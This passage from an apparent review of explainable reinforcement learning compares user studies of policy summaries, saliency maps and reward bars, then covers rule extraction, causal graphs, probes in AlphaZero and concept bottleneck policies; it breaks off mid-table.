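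The other reason is that the answer key awarded a point for writing that the agent paid attention to the area around Pacman, which is also what the green marks showed. Most of the gain came from this answer, so participants may have earned the extra credit just by reporting what was on the screen. Whether they learned something true about the agent depends on whether the maps were faithful, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no ground truth about the agents' reasoning.

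Still, the pattern matches the original argument. Maps helped people identify the information the agent used, and highlights helped them identify its goals, such as eating blue ghosts.

#### What the tasks measure

The descriptions and object choices test a participant's mental model. Huber and colleagues use the choice between agents to measure *appropriate trust*, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. An advantage of this measure is that participants don't have to report how much they trust an agent. But it measures trust only in relative terms, since a participant who picks the better of two bad agents scores correctly even if relying on either might be unwise.

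The third measure was satisfaction, which participants rated on a five-point scale in a questionnaire. After the strategy task, they were more satisfied with highlights than with ordinary clips (3.63 against 3.17, p = 0.021). Maps made no significant difference to satisfaction in either task.

### Reward bars on selected scenes

Septon and colleagues suspected that saliency maps were the weak part of this combination. They kept the two-by-two design but replaced the maps with reward bars. Their 2022 paper reports one study in the highway environment, with 127 participants, and one in Ms. Pac-Man, with 159.

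For each pair of rewards, such as speed and lane changes, participants judged which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. Guessing among these three answers would be right a third of the time.

Reward bars improved accuracy in both games. In the highway game, both groups with bars were more accurate than both groups without them (p between 0.014 and 0.018), and in Ms. Pac-Man the differences were larger (p < 0.001). HIGHLIGHTS alone improved accuracy over ordinary clips in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in the highway game. When people had reward bars, choosing the scenes with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant overall difference in either game.

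The combination looked better when an agent's priorities were close. Septon and colleagues give as examples the Fast and Furious car, which got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and a Pacman agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills.

| Share of correct answers | Ordinary scenes | HIGHLIGHTS | Ordinary scenes and bars | HIGHLIGHTS and bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Furious car | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
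| Blue ghost agent | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

For the car, the pair reached 0.55, compared with 0.44 for bars on ordinary scenes. The paper reports no test of this difference, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.41 to 0.69 and 0.34 to 0.54). The researchers also chose these two cases from several agents and comparisons after seeing the results.

The results for the blue ghost agent give little support for combining policy summaries with local attributions. Adding reward bars to HIGHLIGHTS made almost no difference, and even the best group did slightly worse than guessing.

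#### A different kind of local explanation

These studies don't show whether attributions complement summaries, because reward bars don't measure how much each input influenced a decision. A tall bar for speed, for example, doesn't show whether the truck in the next lane affected the car's decision. The evidence on feature importance therefore comes from the saliency study, where attributions added almost no benefit.

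Septon and colleagues argue that reward bars are more faithful than saliency maps because the agent learns the component values in training and uses them to choose actions. This is only partly right. Their agents used the hybrid reward architecture, so the bars show the values that the agent adds up to choose an action, but these values may not accurately predict the rewards it will receive.

### Why did the combinations add so little?

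#### Moving pictures

Huber and colleagues suspect that people couldn't follow the green marks in a moving video. One participant wrote that the green area "needed to be bigger or more prominent". People mentioned the marks in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers in the strategy task, and in even fewer when choosing between agents.

Septon and colleagues responded by showing reward bars next to still images, while the groups without bars saw videos. The study therefore can't separate the effect of adding bars from the effect of removing video. The bars must have been useful enough to outweigh any loss of context. But replacing video with still images also weakened the summaries, because HIGHLIGHTS then contributed only a handful of images, without the steps before and after that show how a situation develops. A fairer test of the combination would give every group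 the same clips and pause them at the moment the explanation applies to.

#### Misread maps

A heat map can also mislead someone who sees it clearly. In Huber and colleagues' pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when its attention was spread across the screen. They assumed it was considering more information, but it had not yet learned which information mattered.

People who had taken an AI course or done AI research seemed to benefit more. Those who saw highlights with maps chose the better agent 83% of the time, compared with 53% for those who saw highlights alone. But these groups had only four and five people, so one or two different answers would change the figures a lot.

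The maps also had a weakness. They changed in the sanity check with random weights, but not enough when the final layers were random. Those layers do the most to distinguish one action from another, so a map might look much the same whether it explained a left turn or a right turn. So better maps might have helped more.

#### Tasks that favour one explanation

A person choosing between two players mainly needs to see how well they play, which a highlight video shows. Knowing which pixels influenced a move helps little, so this task favours the video. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their question about priorities favoured reward bars just as strongly.

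In their Pacman study, the questions and explanations overlapped even more. The researchers had worked out the correct answers partly by inspecting the agents' Q-values, and the bars displayed Q-values from the same agents, so participants who were shown the bars could see some of the evidence behind the correct answers.

A test of whether two explanations complement each other should use a task that requires both kinds of information. One could ask, for example, whether an agent that avoids ghosts would still do so if the power pills were in different places. Answering this requires knowing both the agent's usual behaviour and the inputs that drive it. Neither study included such a question.

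#### Small samples

With about 30 people in each group, an experiment like Huber and colleagues' has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 15 to 20 percentage points in how often participants choose the better agent. It would often miss a gain of five or ten points. The results are therefore good evidence against a large benefit from adding maps to highlights, but they provide little evidence about a modest one.

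Some later papers test both kinds of explanation, but not together. Boggess and colleagues, for example, ran one study of their team summaries with 20 people and another of their answers to users' questions with 21.

#### Satisfaction is a poor guide

Designers can't tell which explanation works best by asking people which one they like. In the Pacman study, participants who saw reward bars were much more accurate than those who saw highlight videos alone, yet average satisfaction in all three groups was between 5.34 and 5.39 on a seven-point scale. In the highway environment, satisfaction did not differ between groups. In Amitai and colleagues' COViz study, most participants ranked the most effective combination last.

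Huber and colleagues propose showing the summary first and letting people ask for a saliency map, which would come with a written explanation of how to read it. This would reduce the load on the viewer, but it relies on people knowing when they need a map.

### Can local explanations be turned into a global one?

Viewers who see two explanations side by side have to combine them themselves. Some researchers try to do this for them by deriving a description of the whole policy from many local explanations.

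#### Rules from Shapley values

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, argue that Shapley values for individual states don't let anyone reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour. They use the values to derive a simple policy instead:

1. Run the trained agent and record the states it visits.
2. Compute the Shapley value of every feature in each state. A state with four features becomes a list of four scores.
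3. Sort these lists into as many clusters as there are actions, so that similar lists end up together.
4. Look for boundary points that are equally far from the centres of two clusters. These are meant to mark where the policy switches between actions.
5. Find the original states that correspond to the boundary points, and fit a linear rule through them.

For the pole-balancing task CartPole, this turned a deep Q-network into one line:

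$$f = -0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot\theta - 0.018$$

Here $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and a dot means speed. The cart moves left if $f$ is positive and right otherwise. If the cart is stationary at the centre and the pole leans right by 0.1 radians, then $f = -0.127$ and the cart moves right to get underneath the pole. If the pole is already swinging back at a speed of 0.2, then $f = 0.073$ and the cart moves left to slow the swing. Anyone can check the rule by hand, and it scored the maximum of 500 in all ten test episodes.

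It is less clear that the Shapley values contributed much. In any state, they add up to the policy's action minus its average action. If the actions are numbered 0 and 1, and the agent chooses 1 in 60% of states, the values sum to 0.4 when it chooses 1 and to −0.6 when it chooses 0. The sum shows which action the agent chose, but the researchers already knew that from running the agent. No state has a sum halfway between these two, so the boundary points can only be approximate.

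The values also take a lot of computation, a problem that Beechey and Şimşek address with approximations. The obvious comparison is with a rule fitted directly to the recorded states and actions.

#### Leaving the Shapley values out

*ReShap* provides that comparison. It aims to extend Li and colleagues' method to games with images and many actions, as does *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). But it fits its surrogate policy to every recorded state and action, and uses Shapley values only to annotate the result. On CartPole, its linear rules performed about as well as those derived from Shapley values, so the local attributions were not needed to build the global account, at least in this simple task.

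A single linear rule fails in larger games. It has to output an action's number, as if action 9 were slightly more than action 8. In RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, its score fell to almost zero, while decision trees kept 99% of one agent's score and slightly exceeded another's.

For one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents, the global explanation was more useful than the local one. The agent took the same action in all 173,506 recorded steps. Its Shapley values were correctly negligible, because no feature affected its choice, but a reader could learn from them only that no particular feature mattered. The tree describes the agent completely in a single instruction.

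The trees for the other Pacman agents are harder to understand. They test conditions such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, where feature 13 is a number from inside a neural network and has no known meaning. *ReShap* lists this as a limitation. The same kind of tree is readable in Lunar Lander, where the features are quantities such as speed and angle.

A study tested whether 50 people could work out a Pacman decision tree's action from a list of feature values. This measures whether people can follow a flow chart, not whether they understand an agent, and the study did not compare the tree with any other explanation. It is also unclear which tree the study used, because the published tree begins by testing feature 13 and none of the four published questions gives a value for that feature.

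#### One model for both levels

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) derives its global and local explanations from the same model. Its main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players gather resources, build barracks and produce fighting units. Experts first choose features that people understand, such as the number of units of each type. The method then records how these features change during play.

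For each pair of features, a statistical model predicts the change in feature $i$ from feature $j$ and the other features. The effect of $j$ on $i$ in state $s$ is the difference between two predictions:

$$\tau_{ji}(s) = f_i(j = 1,\ \text{rest of } s) - f_i(j = 0,\ \text{rest of } s)$$

By default, 0 is a numerical feature's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The global graph has an arrow from $j$ to $i$ if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. To explain one state, the method puts that state's numbers into the same models and draws weighted arrows.

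An arrow in the global graph represents an effect that holds almost everywhere, so the graph partly shows how typical a reason is. For the same reason, it can omit an effect that matters. If more barracks lead to more soldiers early in the game but fewer later, the signs disagree and the graph has no arrow for that effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping similar situations to recover such effects.

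The causal estimates are correct only if the chosen features include everything relevant, which is a strong assumption when the features are mostly counts of units. Some arrows also describe the game more than the agent. For example, barracks produce soldiers under the game's rules, whatever the policy is. The researchers describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour and do not claim to recover its internal computations.

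The local models predicted the agent's actions better than decision trees did in three of four environments. In a small version of MicroRTS, they were right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the tree. The test included only cases in which the graph contained a cause for the action.

Eight experienced strategy-game players then tried the system. They compared the global graph with their own notes on a recorded game, then predicted what would happen a few steps after a given state. They got 8 out of 8 answers right with the local causal models and 4 out of 8 with Shapley values. If each player answered one question with each method, four did better with the causal models and none did worse. Chance alone would produce a split this one-sided about one time in eight.

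The two conditions also differed in that people with Shapley values could look back at earlier states. More importantly, everyone had already seen the global graph, so the study compares two local explanations and can't show whether the global and local parts work better together. Two arrows running in opposite directions between the same units also confused one expert, who understood them as a trade-off only after the experimenter explained.

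#### How far does one decision extend?

A more modest approach is to widen the local explanation. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from one decision and searches outward for all the connected states in which the agent would take the same action, called the robustness region. It also finds the smallest changes to the state that would alter the action. The method searches environments with discrete states exactly, so it doesn't use a surrogate that could differ from the policy.

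For a car that brakes, the region might include every gap under 10 metres in either lane. This shows where else the agent would brake, which a saliency map doesn't. But it doesn't show how often the agent is in that region, and the agent may brake for different reasons in different parts of it.

### Explanations while people and agents work together

In all the studies discussed so far, people examined an agent at their own pace, but someone who works alongside an agent has much less time. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) considers an operator who can stop an agent that is about to act badly. Explaining every state and expecting the operator to decide immediately may not be feasible, so the paper relies on policy summaries.

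*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested short local explanations in real time in Overcooked, a game where a person and an agent make soup together in a shared kitchen. The agent has a hierarchical policy in which, at every step, a "manager" selects one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in the pot, and a "worker" carries it out. The explanations come directly from the manager's choice, so they are faithful to it.

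In pilot tests, announcing every choice overwhelmed people. The final system made announcements only at certain moments, for example when the person was in the way or the agent changed subtasks, and waited at least six seconds before the next one. Of the 38 participants, 14 read the announcements, 10 heard them and 14 got none. Each played four sessions of 80 seconds.

Explanations did not improve performance. People without them scored 125 on average and people with them scored 114, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Those with explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points per session compared with 4.6 (p = 0.087). The researchers suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent. But if both groups improved at a steady rate, the group with explanations was about 18 points behind in the first session and 4 points behind in the last. They may have improved faster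 because they had more room to improve.

The clearest result was in how people rated their bond with the agent. On a seven-point scale, those who heard the announcements gave an average of 3.2, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who got none (p = 0.003, which remains significant after correction for 13 scales). Some of those who read the announcements said they had hardly noticed them, which may be why text lowered the ratings less than speech did. The quality of the computer voice also varied between browsers, which could have contributed.

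Fernandes and Sardinha trace the problem to the policy. The manager chooses a subtask again at every step, so it can announce one and switch to another a moment later, as one participant noticed. Each announcement correctly described the agent's current choice, but people expected the agent to follow through on it.

The researchers propose building agents that stick to a subtask for longer. A policy summary showing beforehand how often the agent finished what it announced might also have helped participants judge how much to rely on each announcement.

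## How are a policy's internal features matched to human concepts?

*ReShap*'s decision trees for Ms. Pac-Man are hard to read because they test features with no known meaning. If researchers can name likely concepts in advance, such as "a ghost is near", they can search the trained network for features that track them. Alternatively, they can build a policy that must predict the named concepts before acting.

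### Probes and concept activation vectors

A probe is a small model that tries to read a concept from a network's activations. Suppose we want to know whether the highway agent's network contains the concept "boxed in". We label a few thousand states as boxed in or not, run the network on each, and record the activations $z$ at one layer. We then fit a linear function

$$g(z) = w^\top z + b$$

that separates the two groups, and test it on new states. If it is accurate, the layer contains information about being boxed in, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the concept for itself from the positions of the cars.

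The weights $w$ also define a direction in activation space. Moving the activations that way shifts the probe's answer from "no" towards "yes". Kim and colleagues, who introduced the method for image classifiers in 2018, called this direction a concept activation vector, $v$. Their sensitivity score measures how quickly an output $h$ changes as the activations move along it:

$$S(z) = \nabla h(z) \cdot v = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(z + \epsilon v) - h(z)}{\epsilon}$$

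For a policy, $h$ could be the Q-value of braking. Suppose a layer has two activations, the concept direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the gradient of the Q-value is $(2, -1)$. Then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. The score is positive, so making the state slightly more "boxed in" would raise the value of braking. Across many inputs, Kim and colleagues report the share with a positive score. Like a gradient saliency map, the score is only a slope, so it can be zero for a concept that matters.

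### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes on a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search algorithm normally uses these outputs to look ahead, but the researchers studied the network without the search.

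They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Some of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine with separate formulas for material (the worth of each side's pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and so on. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. Software could therefore label every position, which people usually have to do by hand.

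The positions came from 100,000 human games. Most probes learned from 100,000 positions, and the researchers tested them on 30,000 others. Each of the network's 20 layers has 16,384 activations, so an unrestricted probe could easily fit noise. To prevent this, they added a penalty on the weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl(w^\top z_n + b - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

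Here $c_n$ is the concept's value in position $n$, and the penalty pushes most weights to zero. The score for a numerical concept is $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The researchers fitted a new probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in a training run of a million steps to see where and when each concept became readable.

#### When the concepts appeared

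They also fitted a simple formula that predicts AlphaZero's estimate of the result from six Stockfish concepts. The formula's weights show which concepts went along with a better evaluation at each stage.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space (roughly, control of the board) begin to predict AlphaZero's evaluation |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict it too, but only weakly |
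| 25,000 to 60,000 | AlphaZero adopts standard opening moves |
| About 32,000 | Probe scores for many concepts start to rise steeply, and the weights of king safety, threats and mobility grow |
| 128,000 | The worth of each piece, as implied by AlphaZero's evaluations, is close to the conventional values |

An earlier version of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that by 64,000 training steps a probe at the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Probe accuracy typically stopped rising after that layer. The later layers may be used to choose moves, or to compute features that were not on the researchers' list.

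Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared the play of successive versions before seeing the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, that the version at 32,000 had a solid one, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. The weights suggest the same order.

#### The controls

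A high score could have several uninteresting causes, so McGrath and colleagues used three baselines:

- **The raw input.** If a probe can read the concept directly from the board, the network did not have to compute it.
- **An untrained network.** Random weights turn the input into many more numbers, which may make a concept easier to read without any learning.
- **Random labels.** A probe that can predict these is fitting noise. The scores here were zero everywhere.

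Repeating the analysis on a second training run revealed similar patterns. Together, these checks show that training made many concepts more readable.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Several pawn concepts scored close to zero, but the sparsity penalty may be the reason, since a board usually has many pawns and a probe with few non-zero weights can't cover them all. Stockfish's "threats" concept also reflects how serious each threat is, so a low score might mean that AlphaZero detects the same threats but values them differently.

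### Decoded, used and recognised

A successful probe shows that a concept can be decoded from the network, but not that the policy uses the concept or that a person would recognise the network's version of it.

Material imbalance, another of Stockfish's formulas, shows that decoding a concept from a network doesn't establish how the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues could decode material imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and its weight in predicting the evaluation was almost zero. The network may use it in an intermediate step, but it doesn't seem to feed directly into the evaluation.

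Decoding can also pick up the wrong concept. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of 0.996. A probe for the ball's height could therefore reach an $r^2$ of 0.99 on a network that tracks only that paddle, and none of the three baselines would reveal the mistake.

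Each claim needs its own intervention:

| Claim | Intervention | Example in Pong |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents this concept and not a correlate | Change the concept in the input and hold its correlates fixed | Move the ball but not the opponent's paddle, and see whether the probe's reading follows |
| The policy uses it | Change the concept inside the network and leave the input alone | Shift the activations along the "ball height" direction, and see whether the action changes |
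| A person would recognise it | Vary the examples that people see | Show frames with high and low readings, and ask people to sort new ones |

It can be difficult to test whether a network uses a concept by changing the position or the network's activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* gives the example of a queen that shields its own king. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king, so researchers can't remove the concept "the queen can be captured" without adding "the king is in check". Changing the activations avoids this problem, but it can produce activations that no real position would, and the network's output may then be meaningless. McGrath and colleagues used neither method in the paper, so their evidence that AlphaZero uses these concepts is correlational.

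The probe's errors suggest how AlphaZero's version of a concept differs from the human one. In 12 positions, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was far too favourable to White, and in all of them White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search resolves them, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to look a little way ahead. The probe therefore read something close to Stockfish's score but not identical to it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tests recognition directly by asking four top grandmasters to learn and apply new concepts extracted from AlphaZero.

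### Concept bottleneck policies

In a concept bottleneck policy, a concept predictor $g$ turns the state into concept values, and an action head $f$ chooses an action from those alone:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

On the highway, $g$ might output "car ahead: near" and "left lane: free", and $f$ might then select the action "move left". The designer has built these concepts into the network, so nobody has to search for them.

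Training usually combines two goals, as *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_j L_j(c_j, \hat c_j)$$

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The second compares each predicted concept $\hat c_j$ with its label $c_j$, using squared error for numeric concepts and log loss for yes-or-no concepts. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much concept accuracy matters relative to reward.

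The design also makes it easy to correct a mistake while the policy is running. If $g$ wrongly classifies the left lane as free, a person can overwrite that value, and $f$ will recompute the action. Overwriting a value also tests whether the policy uses that concept, since any change in the action must come from the changed value.

#### Robots playing tag

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues trained a team to defend a goal against attackers. An agent could remove an opponent by tagging it at close range. The five types of concept were each opponent's relative position and orientation, whether an opponent was in range, which opponent to pursue, and the attackers' strategy.

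The table shows the defenders' win rates under three policies. One had no concepts, and another had to act on all five concept types. The third had only range, target and strategy, plus a bypass that carried other information from the input to the action head.

| Setting | No concepts | Five types, no bypass | Three types and bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
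| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Real robots, concepts corrected | not possible | 0.95 | 0.00 |

In simulation, the full bottleneck did much better than the policy without concepts. But only the bottleneck policy was trained with concept labels, which gave it extra information about which parts of the input mattered, so this result doesn't show that bottlenecks improve policies in general.

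The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, which made the concept predictions much less accurate. Correcting the predictions raised the full bottleneck's wins from 5 to 19 out of 20 games, so the predictor caused most of the failure and the action head still worked. Correcting only position and orientation gave 16 wins. But an automatic oracle that knew the true values made these corrections, and no human operator could supply several at every step of a fast game.

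Overwriting single concepts also changed the agents' behaviour in sensible ways. Forcing "in range" to be true made the agents much more likely to try to tag, and setting the attackers' strategy to "left" made the defenders move to that side.

#### A shortcut in Pong

The concepts in the tag game mostly describe one opponent at a time. Delfosse and colleagues built SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), which also use relations between objects. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. The second applies fixed functions, such as distance and speed, to these objects. A small neural network learns to act on the results, and VIPER then converts it into a decision tree. In a skiing game, for example, one tree steers right because the player is more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

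Across nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as, or better than, ordinary deep networks. Their Pong agent also played well, but its decision tree compared its own paddle's vertical position with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball. The opponent's paddle may even have been a more reliable signal than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

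To check, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Both the SCoBots and the ordinary deep agents fell to the level of random play. Importance maps of the deep agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked reasonable but did not reveal that the agents would fail without seeing the opponent's paddle. Some of the deep agents' trouble could have come from the unfamiliar sight of a game with no visible opponent, so the researchers made another version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They count the results from both versions as evidence against the maps.

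Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining produced an agent that could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. The bottleneck made the shortcut visible and easy to remove, but did not prevent the agent from learning it. A person still had to read the tree and realise that the rule was bad.

### Does information leak around the concepts?

A concept predictor often outputs a number between 0 and 1, and small differences in that number can affect the action head's choice. Suppose the speed of the car behind would help the highway agent choose actions but is not on the list of concepts. Joint training could produce a predictor that outputs 0.97 for "boxed in" when that car is slow and 0.91 when it is fast. Both values count as "yes", so the concept loss hardly changes, but the action head now receives information about the speed. Passing extra information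 through a concept's value in this way is called *concept leakage*. A person who reads "boxed in: yes" would miss the real reason for the action.

Overwriting the predictions with exact labels removes the leaked information, so a policy that depends on it should get worse. In Zabounidis and colleagues' simulations, the full bottleneck's win rates rose instead, from 0.83 to 0.84, 0.74 to 0.80 and 0.78 to 0.86. This suggests that it did not depend much on leaked information, although the researchers did not design the test for this. The gain from correcting wrong predictions could also have hidden a small loss from removing the leaked information.

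The researchers deliberately included a bypass that lets information affect the action without passing through the concepts. They reduced its correlation with the concepts so that it would not just duplicate them, but it could still carry anything else that affected the action. Nobody can read or correct this information. The researchers expected a wider bypass to make the policy less interpretable, but left a full test to later work.

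Another safeguard is to train the concept predictor and the action head separately. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) freezes the predictor while the action head learns, so the reward can't train the predictor to encode extra information in the decimals of its outputs. The action head may still learn to use information that is there by accident.

Their results show that an agent can perform well with inaccurate concepts. With 1,000 labelled states, their Pong agent earned 99% of the reward of an agent trained on the true concepts, yet 65% of its concept predictions were wrong. Some of these errors may have been small, because the measure counts a position as wrong even if it is off by one pixel. Even so, someone who judged the explanations by the agent's score would have trusted them far too much.

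### What if a concept is missing?

A bottleneck policy has to treat two states in the same way if their concept values are the same. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to limit how much a poor set of concepts can cost. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference in the Q-value of any action between two states that the concepts merge. Then, for every state,

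$$V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi_c}(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $\pi_c$ is the best one that uses only these concepts.

Their example has four squares in a loop. The agent earns 1 point per step on squares 1 and 3 and nothing on 2 and 4, and it can stay or move to a neighbouring square. The concept "the square is even" is enough for perfect play, because the agent should stay on odd squares and move off even ones. This policy has an average value of 9.5. The concept "the number is divisible by 3" separates square 3 from the rest, so it groups square 1, where the agent should stay, with squares 2 and 4, where it should move. The best policy that uses this concept moves on all three and has an average value of 9.1.

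The bound is very loose here. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second concept has $\epsilon = 1.9$, so the formula allows a loss of 380, while the largest actual loss is 0.9. The bound is more useful for identifying which concepts matter than for predicting performance. Raman and colleagues use the idea to choose concepts automatically from a list.

When Zabounidis and colleagues left out position and orientation in the two-against-two game, the win rate fell from 0.83 to 0.23. With only those two concepts, it was still 0.80. So a long list of concepts isn't necessarily complete, and a short one may be enough.

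Relations between objects, such as distance, can matter as much as the objects. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the decision trees got worse in six of the nine games, while the neural version got noticeably worse in only one. A neural network can work out a distance from two positions, but this is hard for a tree that tests one number at a time. Delfosse and colleagues' concepts also cannot describe a maze, which the agent would need in Ms. Pac-Man.

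### Who supplies the labels?

The usual method of joint training needs the true concepts in every state that the agent meets. In Ye and colleagues' five test environments, that meant between 1 and 15 million labelled states. LICORICE reduces this to between 300 and 5,000 in three ways:

- It alternates between learning concepts and learning to act. A better agent reaches new situations, so some of the labels have to come from later in training.
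- It keeps only a random 2% to 10% of the states the agent visits, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.
- It trains five concept predictors and requests labels for the states on which they disagree most.

The table gives reward as a share of the reward that an agent trained on the true concepts receives. Concept error is the share of wrong predictions, except in CartPole, where it is the mean squared error.

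| Environment | Labelled states | Reward | Concept error | Reward with GPT-4o labels | Concept error with GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images | 500 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

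The savings are large, but labelling 300 states is still a lot of work. DoorKey, a small puzzle with a key and a locked door, has 12 concepts, so a person would have to supply 3,600 values. In the experiments, the "human" labels came from the games' code and memory rather than from people, and real annotators would make mistakes.

GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, gave usable labels only in the two simple grid puzzles. It had trouble with exact pixel positions and with quantities such as speed, which require several frames to estimate. Newer models would probably do better, but these results don't show by how much.

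Average accuracy can also be misleading. Raman and colleagues prove that nearly perfect concept predictors can produce a poor policy if their few errors occur in critical states. For example, a self-driving car's predictor may be right in 99% of states and still miss a cyclist the car has to brake for.

*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that tolerates noisy labels. A vision-language model outlines the object that a robot arm needs, such as a microwave's door handle. The policy learns to reproduce this outline as an extra task, but does not have to act on it. With these imperfect outlines, the method had the highest success rate in four of five simulated tasks, and it succeeded 80% of the time on a real arm. Because the policy can also act on other information, a correct outline shows that the network has located the handle, but not that this is why the arm moved.

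### Matching actions to written explanations

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) attach concepts to an agent's actions without placing them inside the policy. They require a concept to make sense to people who know the task, apply to many situations, and relate to the goal. In chess, "king safety" qualifies, but "knight on A4" doesn't, because it doesn't relate to winning.

Their method places actions and explanations in the same mathematical space. One network turns a state and the action taken there into a vector $s_i$, and another turns a sentence into a vector $e_i$. Training minimises

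$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(\lVert s_i - e_i \rVert - y_i\bigr)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 0 if the sentence fits the action and 1 if it doesn't. Matching pairs move together, and mismatched pairs move towards a distance of 1. To explain a new action, the system finds the nearest sentence. In the board game Connect 4, this might be that the move blocks an opponent's win. The system ranked the right explanation first or near the top 88% of the time in Connect 4 and almost always in Lunar Lander.

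The same system can help an agent learn by giving it an extra reward whenever the system finds a meaningful concept in the agent's action. The researchers set the size of this reward in advance. In Connect 4, the agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach a similar win rate, according to the paper's text, although a caption gives the reduction as about 200 training steps. In Lunar Lander, the agent learned about as well as it did with an expert's hand-written rewards.

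Das and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people play. Participants played three scored games, watched a well-trained agent, and then played three more. The Connect 4 test had 75 participants in five groups. Those who saw concept explanations improved significantly more than those who saw only the chosen move, the move with its estimated value, or no explanation at all. Explanations from the trained system worked about as well as error-free ones written from the experts' rules.

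In a Lunar Lander study with 105 people in seven groups, participants improved significantly only when the system both limited its explanations to the most urgent concepts and combined repeated actions into one sentence, such as an instruction to alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps. Plain concept explanations were not enough because the agent acts many times a second and "decreases velocity" applies to almost every action.

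These studies measured how well people learned the game, which is different from understanding the agent. The labels came from rules applied to the board and the move, so any player who made the same move on the same board would get the same explanation. If a Connect 4 agent blocked a win by accident while pursuing a line of its own, the system would still label the move as a block.

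## Can the concepts be found automatically?

Probes and concept bottleneck policies both start from a handwritten list of concepts. Writing the list takes work, and it limits the explanation to ideas that the people who wrote the list already had. An algorithm could help by selecting the useful concepts from a long list, by discovering quantities in the network that nobody has listed, or by naming the quantities it discovers. Selection is the easiest because every candidate already has a name.

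### Selecting concepts from a list

A good set of concepts separates states that call for different actions. Raman and colleagues measure how much a separation matters by the *Q-distance* between two states, which is the largest difference between them in the value of any action:

$$D(s,s') = \max_a \lvert Q(s,a) - Q(s',a) \rvert$$

The *abstraction error* of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the set merges. It is the $\epsilon$ in the bound $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ from the previous section.

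The loop of four squares, where only the odd squares earn a point, shows how to calculate it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying on an odd square forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. An even square is one step away from that, so it is worth 9. These are the Q-values:

| | Stay | Move to either neighbour |
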